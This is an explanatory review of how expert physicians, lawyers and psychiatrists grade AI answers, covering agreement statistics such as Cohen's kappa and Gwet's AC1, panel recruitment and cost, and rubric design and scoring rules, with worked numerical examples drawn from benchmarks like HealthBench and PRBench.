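# Using expert judgment at scale to evaluate AI in medicine, law and psychology

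## Why expert raters are needed and how their agreement is measured

In expert evaluation of AI, trained professionals, usually licensed ones, judge an AI system's answers in their field. The judges are physicians in medicine, attorneys or law professors in law, and psychologists or psychiatrists in mental health. The practice has grown with language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, because these models write free text, such as advice to a patient, a legal memo, or a reply to someone in distress. Such open-ended answers can't be graded by matching them word for word against an answer key, so someone who knows the field has to read them. Professionals are expensive and often grade the same answer differently. Developers therefore tend to collect a limited number of expert grades, measure how far the experts agree, and use a second language model, known as an automated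 grader or LLM judge, for most of the grading.

### Where exam questions fall short

Early tests of medical AI were mostly exams. The best known, MedQA, is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A computer can mark it by comparing letters, so it is cheap to run and anyone can repeat it, but strong models now score too close to full marks for the test to distinguish between them. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash) on 100 MedQA questions, and all four scored between 92% and 96%.

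There are good reasons to doubt that such scores carry over to practice. The scores depend partly on the answer options. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of real patient cases, reports that performance drops when testers change or remove the familiar options. Models can also pick the right option when key parts of the question are missing, which *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) attributes to pattern recognition. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) adds that these tests mostly measure factual recall, often at a single moment, whereas clinical work involves many steps. Physicians at work also don't ask exam questions, so *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) argues for using the questions clinicians really ask and having experts from the matching specialty judge the answers.

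Afrasyab's main experiment shows a kind of failure that an exam score can hide. He took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply would point out that something is missing, qualify its advice or ask a question. GPT-5.5 graded the replies and found that the four models gave a confident, definitive answer in 6% to 28% of the conversations. These rates are rough because the automatic cuts sometimes left a question that a model could still answer. A multiple-choice test can catch some of this behavior. When Afrasyab replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers is correct", the models still chose a wrong option 6% to 18% of the time. But someone has to read a model's full reply to see how it handles a gap in what the patient has said.

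An open medical answer can take many forms and still be correct, so *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) rejects simple string matching for many such tasks. For example, if a patient with high blood pressure asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, "Yes, for a day or two" and "paracetamol would be safer" might both be acceptable. For a patient whose kidneys are failing, only the second might be. The grader therefore needs enough medical knowledge to recognize which differences in wording matter medically.

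Legal work is also hard to grade because two opposite conclusions can both deserve a pass. In *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal writing, Nagl (2026) defines an open-text answer as prose that applies law to facts and for which no key can list every acceptable version. Under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong merely because it departs from the model solution. Graders of legal memos therefore need to know enough law to recognize a good argument that is missing from the rubric.

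A reply to a suicidal user can be factually correct, including the hotline number, and still do harm, for instance by treating a hint about a plan as a figure of speech. The criteria clinicians apply in a related case suggest how much training it takes to judge such replies. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) concerns users who show signs of psychosis. Its raters checked each reply on seven points, including whether it validates, embellishes or challenges a delusion, and whether it fails to refer the user to help. A layperson may well not know whether challenging a delusion should count for or against a reply.

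### From a question to a published score

In HealthBench, for example, a model answers the final user message in a conversation. A physician then checks the answer against a rubric, a list of criteria, and marks each criterion as met or not met. One criterion might be whether the answer sends a user with warning signs to emergency care. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalyzed 60,896 of these marks by 186 physicians. The marks cover 29,511 cases, where each case is one criterion applied to one answer. The median case has two graders.

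The next step is to combine the raters' marks into a single reference label, which is then treated as the correct grade. Studies usually take a majority vote for pass-or-fail marks and the mean for points. Some resolve disagreements by having the raters discuss them or by bringing in another expert, which is called adjudication. A majority vote can't always settle the label. HealthBench's physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, and when only two physicians mark a case, a split leaves no majority.

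To automate the grading, developers then give a language model the conversation, the answer and the criterion, have it mark the criterion as met or not met, and compare its marks with the physicians'. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 (defined below) of 0.709, which is about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another. After this check, the grader marks every criterion for every answer a new model writes, without physicians. The published score is the share of the available points that the model earned.

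Physicians write the grading criteria once, and a model applies them from then on. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) calls this the dominant answer to the cost of expert grading, but objects that researchers measure the models carefully and hardly ever check whether the rubric is a sound instrument. A physician's criterion can be medically correct and still measure badly.

Validating an automated grader depends heavily on comparing it with physicians, and researchers make this comparison in many ways. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 healthcare studies with automated graders and found that the choice of statistic depends on the form of the grade. Researchers commonly use Cohen's kappa or the intraclass correlation for categories and ranked scales, a correlation for continuous scores, and standard classification measures such as F1 for labels. They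 report win rates when the grader picks the better of two answers.

### The agreement measures

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which two raters give the same grade. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. If two clinicians each passed 90 of 100 answers at random, without reading them, they would still agree on about 82, because they would both pass about 81 and both fail about 1.

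Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck. Write p for the share of answers on which the raters agree, and p₁ and p₂ for the share that each rater passes. The agreement to expect by chance is

e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and kappa is

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Gwet's AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed as an alternative, has the same form with a different chance term. With q for the average of the two pass rates,

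e′ = 2q(1 − q)

AC1 = (p − e′) / (1 − e′).

Suppose two clinicians grade 100 answers. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree on the other 10, with each clinician passing five that the other fails. Each clinician therefore passes 90, and raw agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The chance term for AC1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

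If the clinicians instead rate 100 answers of more mixed quality, they might both pass 45, both fail 45, and split on 10 as before. Each clinician would then pass half the answers, so the chance term would be 0.5 for both kappa and AC1, and both statistics would be 0.80. Kappa would nearly double, although raw agreement would still be 0.90.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement in real clinical data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), pairs of raters, most of them psychiatrists, interviewed 67 patients for personality disorders. One pair agreed about antisocial personality disorder in 17 of 19 patients, judging that 16 did not have it and one did. Their agreement was 89%, with a kappa of 0.441 and an AC1 of 0.870, close to the results in the invented example. Another pair saw eight patients, agreed that seven did not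 have avoidant personality disorder, and differed on the eighth, which gave 88% agreement and a kappa of zero.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, conclude that AC1 is the better measure. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar case for AC1 from three evaluators' ratings of 57 clinical trials. The case is weaker than it looks, because AC1 can be high even when raters often disagree about which answers to fail. In the first set of 100 answers, at least one clinician failed 15, but both failed only five of those. If the purpose is to catch dangerous answers, that is poor agreement, and the kappa of 0.44 reflects it better than the AC1 of 0.88. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) explains that when both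 raters have the same pass rate, AC1's chance term equals the expected rate of disagreement, whereas kappa's equals the expected rate of agreement. The two clinicians who pass 90% at random and agree on 82 answers in 100 therefore have a kappa of 0, as they should, but an AC1 of 0.78.

The remaining measures need less explanation.

- The intraclass correlation (ICC), for grades on a points scale, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers and not from raters or error.
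- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for any number of raters, for several kinds of scale and with some grades missing.
- Macro F1, a common measure for automated graders, is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for passes and one for fails, each of which is high only if the grader finds most of the answers in that group and puts few others there.

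Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, illustrate the ICC with a toy example in which the true variance is 9.6 and the error variance is 12.8, giving an ICC of 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43. They then list ten forms of the ICC, which can give different results on the same data, so a reader can learn very little from an ICC without knowing which form was used. The most important choice here is between the ICC of a single rater, which measures how far to trust one expert's grade, and the ICC of the mean of several raters, which is generally higher because their errors partly cancel. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 US law professors graded the same essays, and the reliability was 0.58 for one professor and 0.96 for the mean of all 17.

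Another choice is whether to measure consistency or absolute agreement. If one grader always gives two points less than another, their scores are perfectly consistent but never agree. An ordinary correlation doesn't account for this difference either, so Geijer and colleagues advise against using one in place of an agreement measure.

For the two sets of 100 answers, with one clinician's grades as the reference for macro F1, the figures are:

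| Measure | 85 joint passes, 5 joint fails, 10 splits | 45 joint passes, 45 joint fails, 10 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Macro F1 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Alpha and macro F1 move with kappa. When fails are rare, a handful of disagreements about them is enough to pull all three down.

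### Why figures from different studies do not line up

Grades in this field are usually skewed toward passing, because current models write mostly acceptable answers. On HealthBench, physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Weaker models or harder questions would change the pass rate, and that alone would change kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

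Kappa can even rank real studies in the opposite order from raw agreement and AC1. In Afrasyab's study, two independent clinicians graded the same 50 answers and agreed on 74% of them, with a kappa of 0.47. The psychiatric pair above agreed on 89% of their patients, with a kappa of 0.441. The clinicians' kappa is slightly higher, but their raw agreement is much lower, as is their AC1 (0.50 against 0.870). Samples this small also make the figures imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Afrasyab's kappa runs from 0.24 to 0.68.

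The choice of measure can affect the agreement figure as much as the raters do. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had physicians grade answers to real patients' questions and reported Randolph's kappa, which bases chance agreement on the number of categories, regardless of how often raters use each one. It gives 0.80 for both sets of 100 answers above. Agreement also depends on what the raters judge. When the physicians judged whole answers, their agreement was 0.74 on correctness, 0.71 on relevance and only 0.24 on whether the answer warned of risks. In the psychosis study, three automated graders had kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 against the human consensus, while the figures for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Its stated reason for preferring kappa to F1 was that kappa copes well with lopsided grades. Kappa corrects for chance, but the table shows that its size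 still depends on how lopsided the grades are.

For these reasons, nobody can rank two studies by their agreement figures alone. Geijer and colleagues state that kappa values cannot be reliably compared across studies. Nagl finds the same problem in law, where studies test automated graders against different references and rarely report how far the human graders agreed. To compare studies, a reader needs at least the measure and its version, the pass rate, the number of raters and the reference used. A table showing how many items both raters passed, both failed or split on would be better still, since anyone can compute the other two-rater measures from it. But many studies report no agreement figure, including 10 of the 14 expert-graded studies that Bologna and colleagues checked.

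The verbal labels used to interpret agreement coefficients are only conventions. For the ICC, Koo and Li suggest "poor" below 0.5, "moderate" up to 0.75, "good" up to 0.9 and "excellent" above that, but they say there is no standard value for acceptable reliability. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* prints their scale beside another that starts "good" at 0.60 and "excellent" at 0.75, so an ICC of 0.80 is "good" or "excellent" depending on the scale. For Krippendorff's alpha, *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) repeats Krippendorff's advice that 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. The most common bands for kappa come from Landis and Koch, who admitted that the cutoffs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation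 of common AC1*.

Uneven grades also affect whether data meet the cut-offs. The clinicians agreed on 90 answers in 100 in both sets, but by Krippendorff's standard their data were unreliable in the first (alpha 0.45) and satisfactory in the second (0.80). The ICC has a similar problem. It can be low because the raters differ or because the answers vary little in quality.

### Agreeing and being right

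All the measures above, when applied to raters, assess reliability, which is whether raters give the same answer the same grade. They don't establish validity, which is whether the grade is right, for example whether an answer that passes really is safe advice or sound law. *Measuring what matters in healthcare*, a guide to building clinical questionnaires and tests, explicitly warns against taking reliability statistics as evidence of validity.

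If a pass-or-fail question has a correct answer, one of the two raters must be wrong whenever they disagree, so the clinicians in the example made at least 10 errors in their 200 grades. Both could also be wrong in any or all of their 90 agreements, because they may have learned the same outdated rule or missed the same drug interaction.

Establishing the validity of expert ratings requires a standard independent of the raters. Medicine sometimes has one. *ClinEdge*, for example, takes its correct answers from what happened to the patient. Most open-ended answers have no such standard, so evaluators have to rely on expert consensus instead. An automated grader that matches this consensus also reproduces any mistakes the experts share.

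The distinction between agreement and correctness is especially important for automated graders because they can be very consistent. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three language models and three human examiners graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Agreement averaged 0.71 between pairs of models and 0.47 between pairs of humans on a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. Most of the difference came from three answers to a single question, on a point the regulations don't address. Without those three, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the humans and 0.79 for the models. The models agreed with one another on those three answers while the examiners disagreed, but the agreement figures can't show which group read the law better.

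Afrasyab compared the verdicts of four language models from four companies with those of two independent clinicians, who graded the same 50 answers without seeing the models' verdicts. For 31 answers, all four models judged that the reply had handled the missing information appropriately. The stricter clinician agreed on 74% of those 31 and the more lenient one on 84%. Afrasyab explains that language models share errors, so a unanimous panel provides less independent confirmation than its size suggests. The percentages are rough because they are based on only 31 answers, and neither clinician is an infallible reference, since the two often disagreed with each other.

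## Recruiting and checking the experts

In these evaluations, experts write questions and rubrics, check one another's drafts, and grade answers. A panel's size means little unless we know which of these jobs its members did. OpenAI had 262 physicians work on HealthBench, but the marks that Borgohain and Mariathas reanalyzed came from only 186. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) used only 11, who checked that the instructions for its 100 tasks were clear and the medicine accurate. In each task, an AI agent works in a patient's electronic records, for instance by prescribing a drug. Code and a language model then grade what the agent does.

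In law, professionals wrote all 1,100 questions and rubrics in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 500 of them legal and the rest financial. Attorneys also wrote the 413 questions on US law in *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that can search case law and the web. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers graded AI answers to 30 existing tasks from commercial practice, such as revising an indemnification clause.

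The mental health panels below all graded chatbot replies to simulated users. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 360 replies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a safety benchmark for conversations about suicide, on 90 conversations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, which simulates users with conditions such as psychosis or depression. They had doctors rate 375 single replies.

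| Field | Study | Experts | Recruitment, checks and training | Experts per answer | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | HealthBench | 262 physicians | OpenAI recruited them | Median of 2 per criterion | – |
| Medicine | Liu and colleagues, PhysicianBench | 11 physicians | Several rounds of review with a checklist | Reviewed tasks, not answers | – |
| Law | Akyürek and colleagues, PRBench | 182 legal and financial professionals; law degree for legal tasks | Résumé checks and qualification tests | 2, on a sample of 101 tasks | – |
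| Law | Drozdov and colleagues, Legal Research Bench | 15 practicing attorneys, 15 years' experience on average | A second attorney reviewed each question | 3, on a sample of 45 answers | About 4 hours to build each question |
| Law | Yang and colleagues, JudgmentBench | 51 lawyers, 3 to 35 years' experience | 11 from two law firms, 40 through a data company | Usually 1 | 242 hours, valued at $48,500 |
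| Mental health | Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists, 4 to 13 years' experience | Chosen for their differences; 90-minute calibration session | 3 | – |
| Mental health | Bentley and colleagues, VERA-MH | 6 licensed clinicians, 8 to 21 years' experience | All from one company; training and feedback along the way | 3 | Part of their regular jobs |
| Mental health | Weilnhammer and colleagues, SIM-VAIL | 27 doctors, 24 in the UK and 3 in the US | Online platform; license numbers checked; instructions with worked examples | 1 for 270 replies, 2 or 3 for 105 | $65 per session (median 22 minutes) |

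Panel size seems to depend more on the task than on the profession. Writing is easy to divide up because each specialist can draft a question and its rubric independently. PRBench's 182 professionals wrote about six questions each. A study of whether experts agree needs several people to evaluate the same answer, and each extra person adds to the cost. The mental health panels in the table are small mainly for that reason. *CounselBench* (2025) had 100 mental health professionals produce 2,000 evaluations of answers to questions from a counseling forum, so the field can also support a large panel.

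Recruitment channels differ more clearly by field. A doctor needs only a minute or two to rate one chatbot reply, so Weilnhammer and colleagues could buy ratings in short sessions on Prolific, a marketplace for research participants. The JudgmentBench lawyers had up to an hour for the three evaluations in a task. Yang and colleagues value an hour at $1,000 for the law-firm attorneys, who took part through their firms' pro bono programs, and at $125 for the lawyers supplied by the data company Snorkel AI. These imputed values, which are not payments, imply that the firm attorneys contributed about 21 of the 242 hours, or 9% of the time and 43% of the value. A benchmark that used only large-firm attorneys would cost several times as much per hour, unless the firms donated the time.

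### Many experts or much overlap

Experts can use their time to grade new answers or to grade answers that a colleague has already graded. HealthBench leans toward new answers, with about 2.1 marks per case on average. Jafari and colleagues instead had each of their three psychiatrists rate all 360 replies on eight scales, or 2,880 ratings per person. With the same effort, the psychiatrists could have rated 1,080 replies once each.

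When every expert rates the same answers, analysts can tell a strict rater from a bad batch of answers. If two psychiatrists rate the same 360 replies and one's average is half a point lower, the gap must come from the psychiatrists. A HealthBench physician who fails many answers could be strict or could have been given weak answers. To tell which, analysts need a statistical model that relies on the cases physicians happen to share.

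The psychiatric panel's weakness is that it has only three people. With more replies, we could measure more precisely how these three differ, but we would learn nothing about psychiatrists elsewhere. Jafari and colleagues therefore present their result as proof that certified experts can fail to agree, not as an estimate for the profession.

Confidence intervals don't always show how much a result depends on which experts were recruited. Bentley and colleagues computed theirs by repeatedly resampling the 90 conversations, so the intervals reflect how the results might change with other conversations but not with other clinicians. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, and the researchers warn that a shared employer's habits and risk policies may have inflated agreement. With a larger panel, researchers can check directly how much the result depends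 on any one expert. When Yang and colleagues removed each of their 51 lawyers in turn, the overall preference for higher-quality answers barely changed. With three psychiatrists, the same test would discard a third of the data each time.

The VERA-MH study rotated its experts, so no one had to read all 90 conversations. Each conversation had three raters: one of two psychologists and two of four counselors and therapists. The drawback is that the two psychologists never rated the same conversation, so their ratings can't be compared directly.

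JudgmentBench has little overlap in the texts its lawyers read. They completed 3,069 evaluations, in sets of three per task, so about 34 lawyers worked on each task. But Yang and colleagues had generated 50 versions of every answer at each quality level, and the evaluations cover 2,274 different texts, an average of about 1.35 lawyers per text. When two lawyers disagree, they may therefore have read different answers. This design suits the study's purpose of testing whether lawyers can recover known differences in quality, but it makes the data a poor source on how two lawyers grade the same document.

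SIM-VAIL's 270 replies with a single rating have a similar limitation. They can show whether doctors' ratings tend to rise and fall with an automated grader's, but only the other 105 can show whether the doctors agree with one another.

The legal benchmarks that rely on automated graders spread the writing across experts but have more than one expert grade the same answers. PRBench used 182 people for writing, then had two experts grade two models' answers on each of 101 tasks. Legal Research Bench used 15 attorneys to write and review, and three to grade the same 45 answers. This is probably the best use of limited expert time, because writing benefits from varied knowledge, while measuring agreement requires experts to grade the same answers. However, the graded sample may be too small to represent the benchmark. Legal Research Bench's 45 answers come from 15 of its 413 questions, which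 span eight areas of law, so the check can include only a few questions from most areas.

### What a license shows

A license shows that someone met one profession's requirements in one jurisdiction and may practice there. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the most thorough license check in the table. They collected each doctor's license number and looked it up by hand in the professional registry, which is sensible when recruiting people online for $65 a session. PRBench requires a law degree or its foreign equivalent for legal tasks, but in most of the US a graduate still has to pass a bar exam before practicing. The résumé checks and qualification tests partly make up for that, and a test can screen for skills that registries don't record.

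Jurisdiction matters most in law. PRBench's legal and financial questions touch 114 countries and territories and 47 US jurisdictions, more than any one lawyer can know. Akyürek and colleagues limited contributors to topics within their expertise and encouraged them to indicate the relevant jurisdiction in the question. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, gives the example of a client who may claim to have been scammed when the offense that fits the facts under Chinese law is illegal fundraising, not fraud. An American attorney with decades of practice could miss the difference. Legal Research Bench avoids much of the problem by covering only US law and giving an "as of" date when the law might change.

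In medicine and mental health, the larger gap is in the experts' specialties. Of SIM-VAIL's 27 doctors, 17 gave no specialty, and the other ten were six family doctors, three non-specialist doctors and an anesthesiologist. Family doctors see a lot of depression and anxiety, but judging a subtle reply to a user with mania or psychosis is closer to a psychiatrist's work. A psychiatrist also rated 270 whole conversations for the study, but he was the lead researcher and had helped write the simulated users' profiles, so he was hardly an independent check. PhysicianBench's tasks come from 21 specialties, so its 11 reviewers could not have included a different specialist for each. JudgmentBench addressed the problem of specialty by letting lawyers skip tasks outside their field, which depends on their recognizing the limits of their knowledge.

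The VERA-MH study gives weak evidence about whether the type of training matters. Its raters split two to one on 113 ratings, and the psychologist was the dissenter in only seven of them. If all three raters had been equally likely to dissent, we would expect about 38. The psychologists may have applied the rubric more consistently because of their doctoral training, or these two people may just have been careful raters. Two psychologists are too few to tell which explanation is right.

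An excellent clinician may never have scored a text against a rubric, and a license doesn't certify experience in grading. The studies prepared their raters in very different ways. The psychiatrists went through every scale together, rated practice examples and discussed their discrepancies for 90 minutes. The VERA-MH clinicians had training and calibration before they started, and the researchers measured agreement and gave general feedback after each set of 30 conversations. SIM-VAIL's doctors had an instruction sheet with examples of safe and concerning replies.

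More preparation should make grades more consistent, but raters who have learned to apply one team's definitions may agree because of that training, not because clinicians in general would see the replies that way. Bentley and colleagues say they don't know whether their results would hold without intensive training and interim clarification. Preparation doesn't guarantee agreement either. The psychiatrists still disagreed widely after their session, more because of their clinical outlooks than because of the instructions.

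Researchers can check how experts behave during grading. Weilnhammer and colleagues planned to exclude any doctor whose scores hardly varied, a sign of clicking through, and any doctor who had seen too narrow a range of replies. No doctor met either criterion. Such rules can catch inattention, but they would miss a doctor who reads every reply closely and misjudges them. Researchers can also check for prior involvement in the project. One of the six VERA-MH clinicians had helped to develop the simulated users, so the researchers dropped that person's ratings of how realistic the users were and kept the safety ratings.

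### The cost of grading by hand

Building Legal Research Bench took about four attorney-hours per question, or roughly 1,650 hours for all 413. Spread over 15 attorneys, that is 110 hours each, almost three full working weeks. Grading every answer by hand would have added another large bill. Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 models, and the JudgmentBench lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to grade one answer against a rubric. Combining the two gives a rough illustration:

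413 questions × 13 models = 5,369 answers

5,369 × 4.73 minutes ≈ 420 hours for one rater

3 raters ≈ 1,270 hours

Three raters would cost about $159,000 at the $125 an hour that Yang and colleagues use for the data company's lawyers, and $1.27 million at the law-firm rate.

This is only an illustration, because the two benchmarks set different tasks, and the true figure is probably higher. A median understates the total when some answers take much longer than the rest. Answers in Legal Research Bench cite between 4 and 11 authorities on average, depending on the model, and a single invalid link means the whole answer is graded as wrong. A human grader would have to open and read those sources, which could easily take more than five minutes.

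Even so, three attorneys grading all 13 models would spend fewer hours than it took to build the questions. But the questions only have to be built once, while each new model would need another 98 attorney-hours from a panel of three. By this estimate, total grading time would exceed the time spent building the questions at the 17th model. The 13 models all came out between February and June 2026, so keeping up with releases at that rate would take about 250 attorney-hours a month. Running each model more than once adds to the grading. Akyürek and colleagues evaluated 20 models three times each, which makes 30,000 answers to grade on the 500 legal questions alone, or nearly 2,400 hours for one rater at the JudgmentBench pace.

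Having three attorneys grade only the 45 check answers takes about 11 hours at the same pace, less than 1% of the 1,270.

Short mental health replies are much cheaper to grade. SIM-VAIL's 31 paid sessions produced 488 ratings for about $2,000, or roughly $4 each. At that rate, having one doctor rate each of the 6,329 exchanges in the full dataset would cost about $26,000. The doctors scored only how concerning the reply was and how realistic the user seemed, whereas the automated grader scored each reply on 13 mental health measures. The VERA-MH clinicians had a heavier task, reading conversations of up to 20 turns or 4,000 words and completing a 30-item safety form for each.

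Developers can also write fewer criteria by reusing them across cases. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed part of HealthBench's case-by-case criteria into 29 reusable principles, and two experts checked a tenth of the sorting by hand. Yang and colleagues used the principles to train and guide models, but still tested the results with rubrics that human experts had written for each case.

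## Writing rubrics that others can apply

A rubric lets other people, or a language model, grade answers that its author never sees. These graders may know far less law or medicine than the author, so the author has to write everything they would look for in an answer into the rubric.

### How PRBench's experts write a rubric

Akyürek and colleagues describe each step in writing and checking PRBench's legal and financial criteria, and have published all 19,356 of them. The professional who writes a question also writes 10 to 30 criteria for it. A second expert edits the draft and sends back comments, and an automated check flags criteria that break the project's rules of form. Reviewers read a random sample. Finally, an expert who did not help write the task marks each criterion "agree" or "disagree", depending on whether it is accurate, relevant and well constructed, and gives a short reason.

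The rules of form should lead two graders to the same verdict:

- A criterion must be atomic, meaning that it tests one thing. "Names the filing deadline and the right court" leaves a grader unsure what to do with an answer that gets only the deadline right.
- It must be binary. An answer either meets it or doesn't, and most readers should agree which.
- It must be self-contained. "States the correct deadline" sends the grader off to look up the law, but "states that the deadline is 30 days" doesn't.
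- Criteria must not overlap, because an answer would then pay twice for the same mistake. Together they should cover everything in a perfect answer.

One of the published rubrics grades answers to a New Hampshire lawyer whose client filmed a police officer during a warrantless search and now faces a felony wiretapping charge. An answer earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals case on recording the police, and 3 points for suggesting that the lawyer talk to the prosecutor before filing a motion. It loses points for mentioning *State v. Gerring*. A grader can apply all three criteria without knowing either case.

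The published samples also show how hard the rules are to follow. Four criteria in the wiretapping rubric, all rated critically important, depend on whether the officer could reasonably expect not to be recorded. An answer that omits this one argument misses at least 32 points. In the finance sample, one criterion gives 10 points for naming all four steps on a list and none for naming only three.

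The rubric writer sets a criterion's weight by first picking one of six levels of importance, then a whole number within that level's range. Weights of +8 to +10 are for points an answer must include to address the question, and +1 to +3 are for optional extras. Weights of −8 to −10 are for errors that make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical. Akyürek and colleagues expect the two-step choice to make weights less erratic.

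The independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. That is high, but the median legal rubric has 17 criteria, so we should expect about one disputed criterion in each. It is also easier to agree with a finished criterion than to arrive at it independently, and a reviewer who marks criteria one by one may miss that an important one is absent. Experts who accept a criterion can still disagree about whether a particular answer meets it. When two experts graded the same PRBench answers, their kappa was 0.59.

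Independent drafts help protect against a single author's blind spots. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same rules and weights for Chinese legal questions, but several legal experts separately drafted a rubric for each question before reviewers merged the drafts. The team then had a large, a medium and a small model from the same family answer every question. If a smaller model outscored a larger one, or the scores barely differed, the team treated the rubric as suspect. An AI-assisted workflow proposed repairs, which legal experts confirmed. The team removed questions that still failed to separate the models.

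This is a cheap way to find vague criteria, but it assumes that the largest model usually gives the best answer. A sound rubric would therefore also look defective if all three models got the question wrong. Writing the reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions cost about $154,000, and 649 of those questions were kept, so each finished question cost roughly $237.

### Turning marks into a score

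PRBench scores an answer in the same way as HealthBench:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria that are true of the answer) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back. The rubric gives +10 for stating the landlord's deadline, +6 for advising a written demand and +4 for mentioning small claims court. It takes off 5 for claiming that the tenant must hire a lawyer. An answer states the deadline and mentions small claims court, but it forgets the written demand and wrongly insists on a lawyer. Its score is

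(10 + 4 − 5) / (10 + 6 + 4) = 9 / 20 = 0.45.

The same answer fails under all-pass grading, because an answer counts as correct only if it meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults.

The table compares these two rules with two others. Akyürek and colleagues use one of them, the min-normalized score, to compare categories of criteria. The grader adds the largest possible penalty to the numerator and the denominator, which here gives (9 + 5) / (20 + 5) = 0.56. The other rule gives every criterion equal weight, and avoiding the fault counts as meeting a criterion.

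| Answer | PRBench score | Min-normalized | Equal weights | All-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Fail |
| Deadline and court, with the fault | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.50 | Fail |
| Deadline only, no fault | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Fail |
| All three points, with the fault | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Fail |
| All three points, no fault | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass |

PRBench's scoring rewards covering the important points and lets good points offset bad ones. The answer with all three points and a false claim scores 0.75, well above the short answer with no false claims. Equal weighting counts points without regard to their importance, so the answers in the second and third rows get the same score.

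Min-normalization keeps the score from depending on whether a criterion is worded as a fault or a merit. In the example, the rubric writer could have given +5 to an answer that doesn't claim the tenant needs a lawyer, instead of penalizing one that does. This would raise the ordinary score from 0.45 to 0.56 for the same answer, while the min-normalized score is 0.56 with either wording. However, min-normalization also gives a blank answer 0.20 because it contains no mistakes.

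A single answer can score below zero on PRBench. Akyürek and colleagues average the raw scores and clip only the model's overall average to the range from 0 to 1, so a harmful answer lowers the average more than a blank one does. If they clipped each answer's score separately, the two would count the same.

All-pass grading suits work that one missing element would make unusable, but it becomes harder to pass as rubrics get longer. An answer with a 95% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria would meet all of them only 42% of the time if the criteria were independent. One mistaken criterion can also make every good answer fail. If PRBench's disputed criteria were spread randomly across rubrics, about two-thirds of 17-item rubrics would contain at least one.

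*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule in between for 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. An answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria earns nothing. Credit then rises in equal steps, from 1/21 (about 5%) for 10 criteria to 100% for all 30. The rule is meant to stop models from earning credit for scattered correct remarks, and it lowers scores a lot. GPT-5.2, the best of 11 models, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9%.

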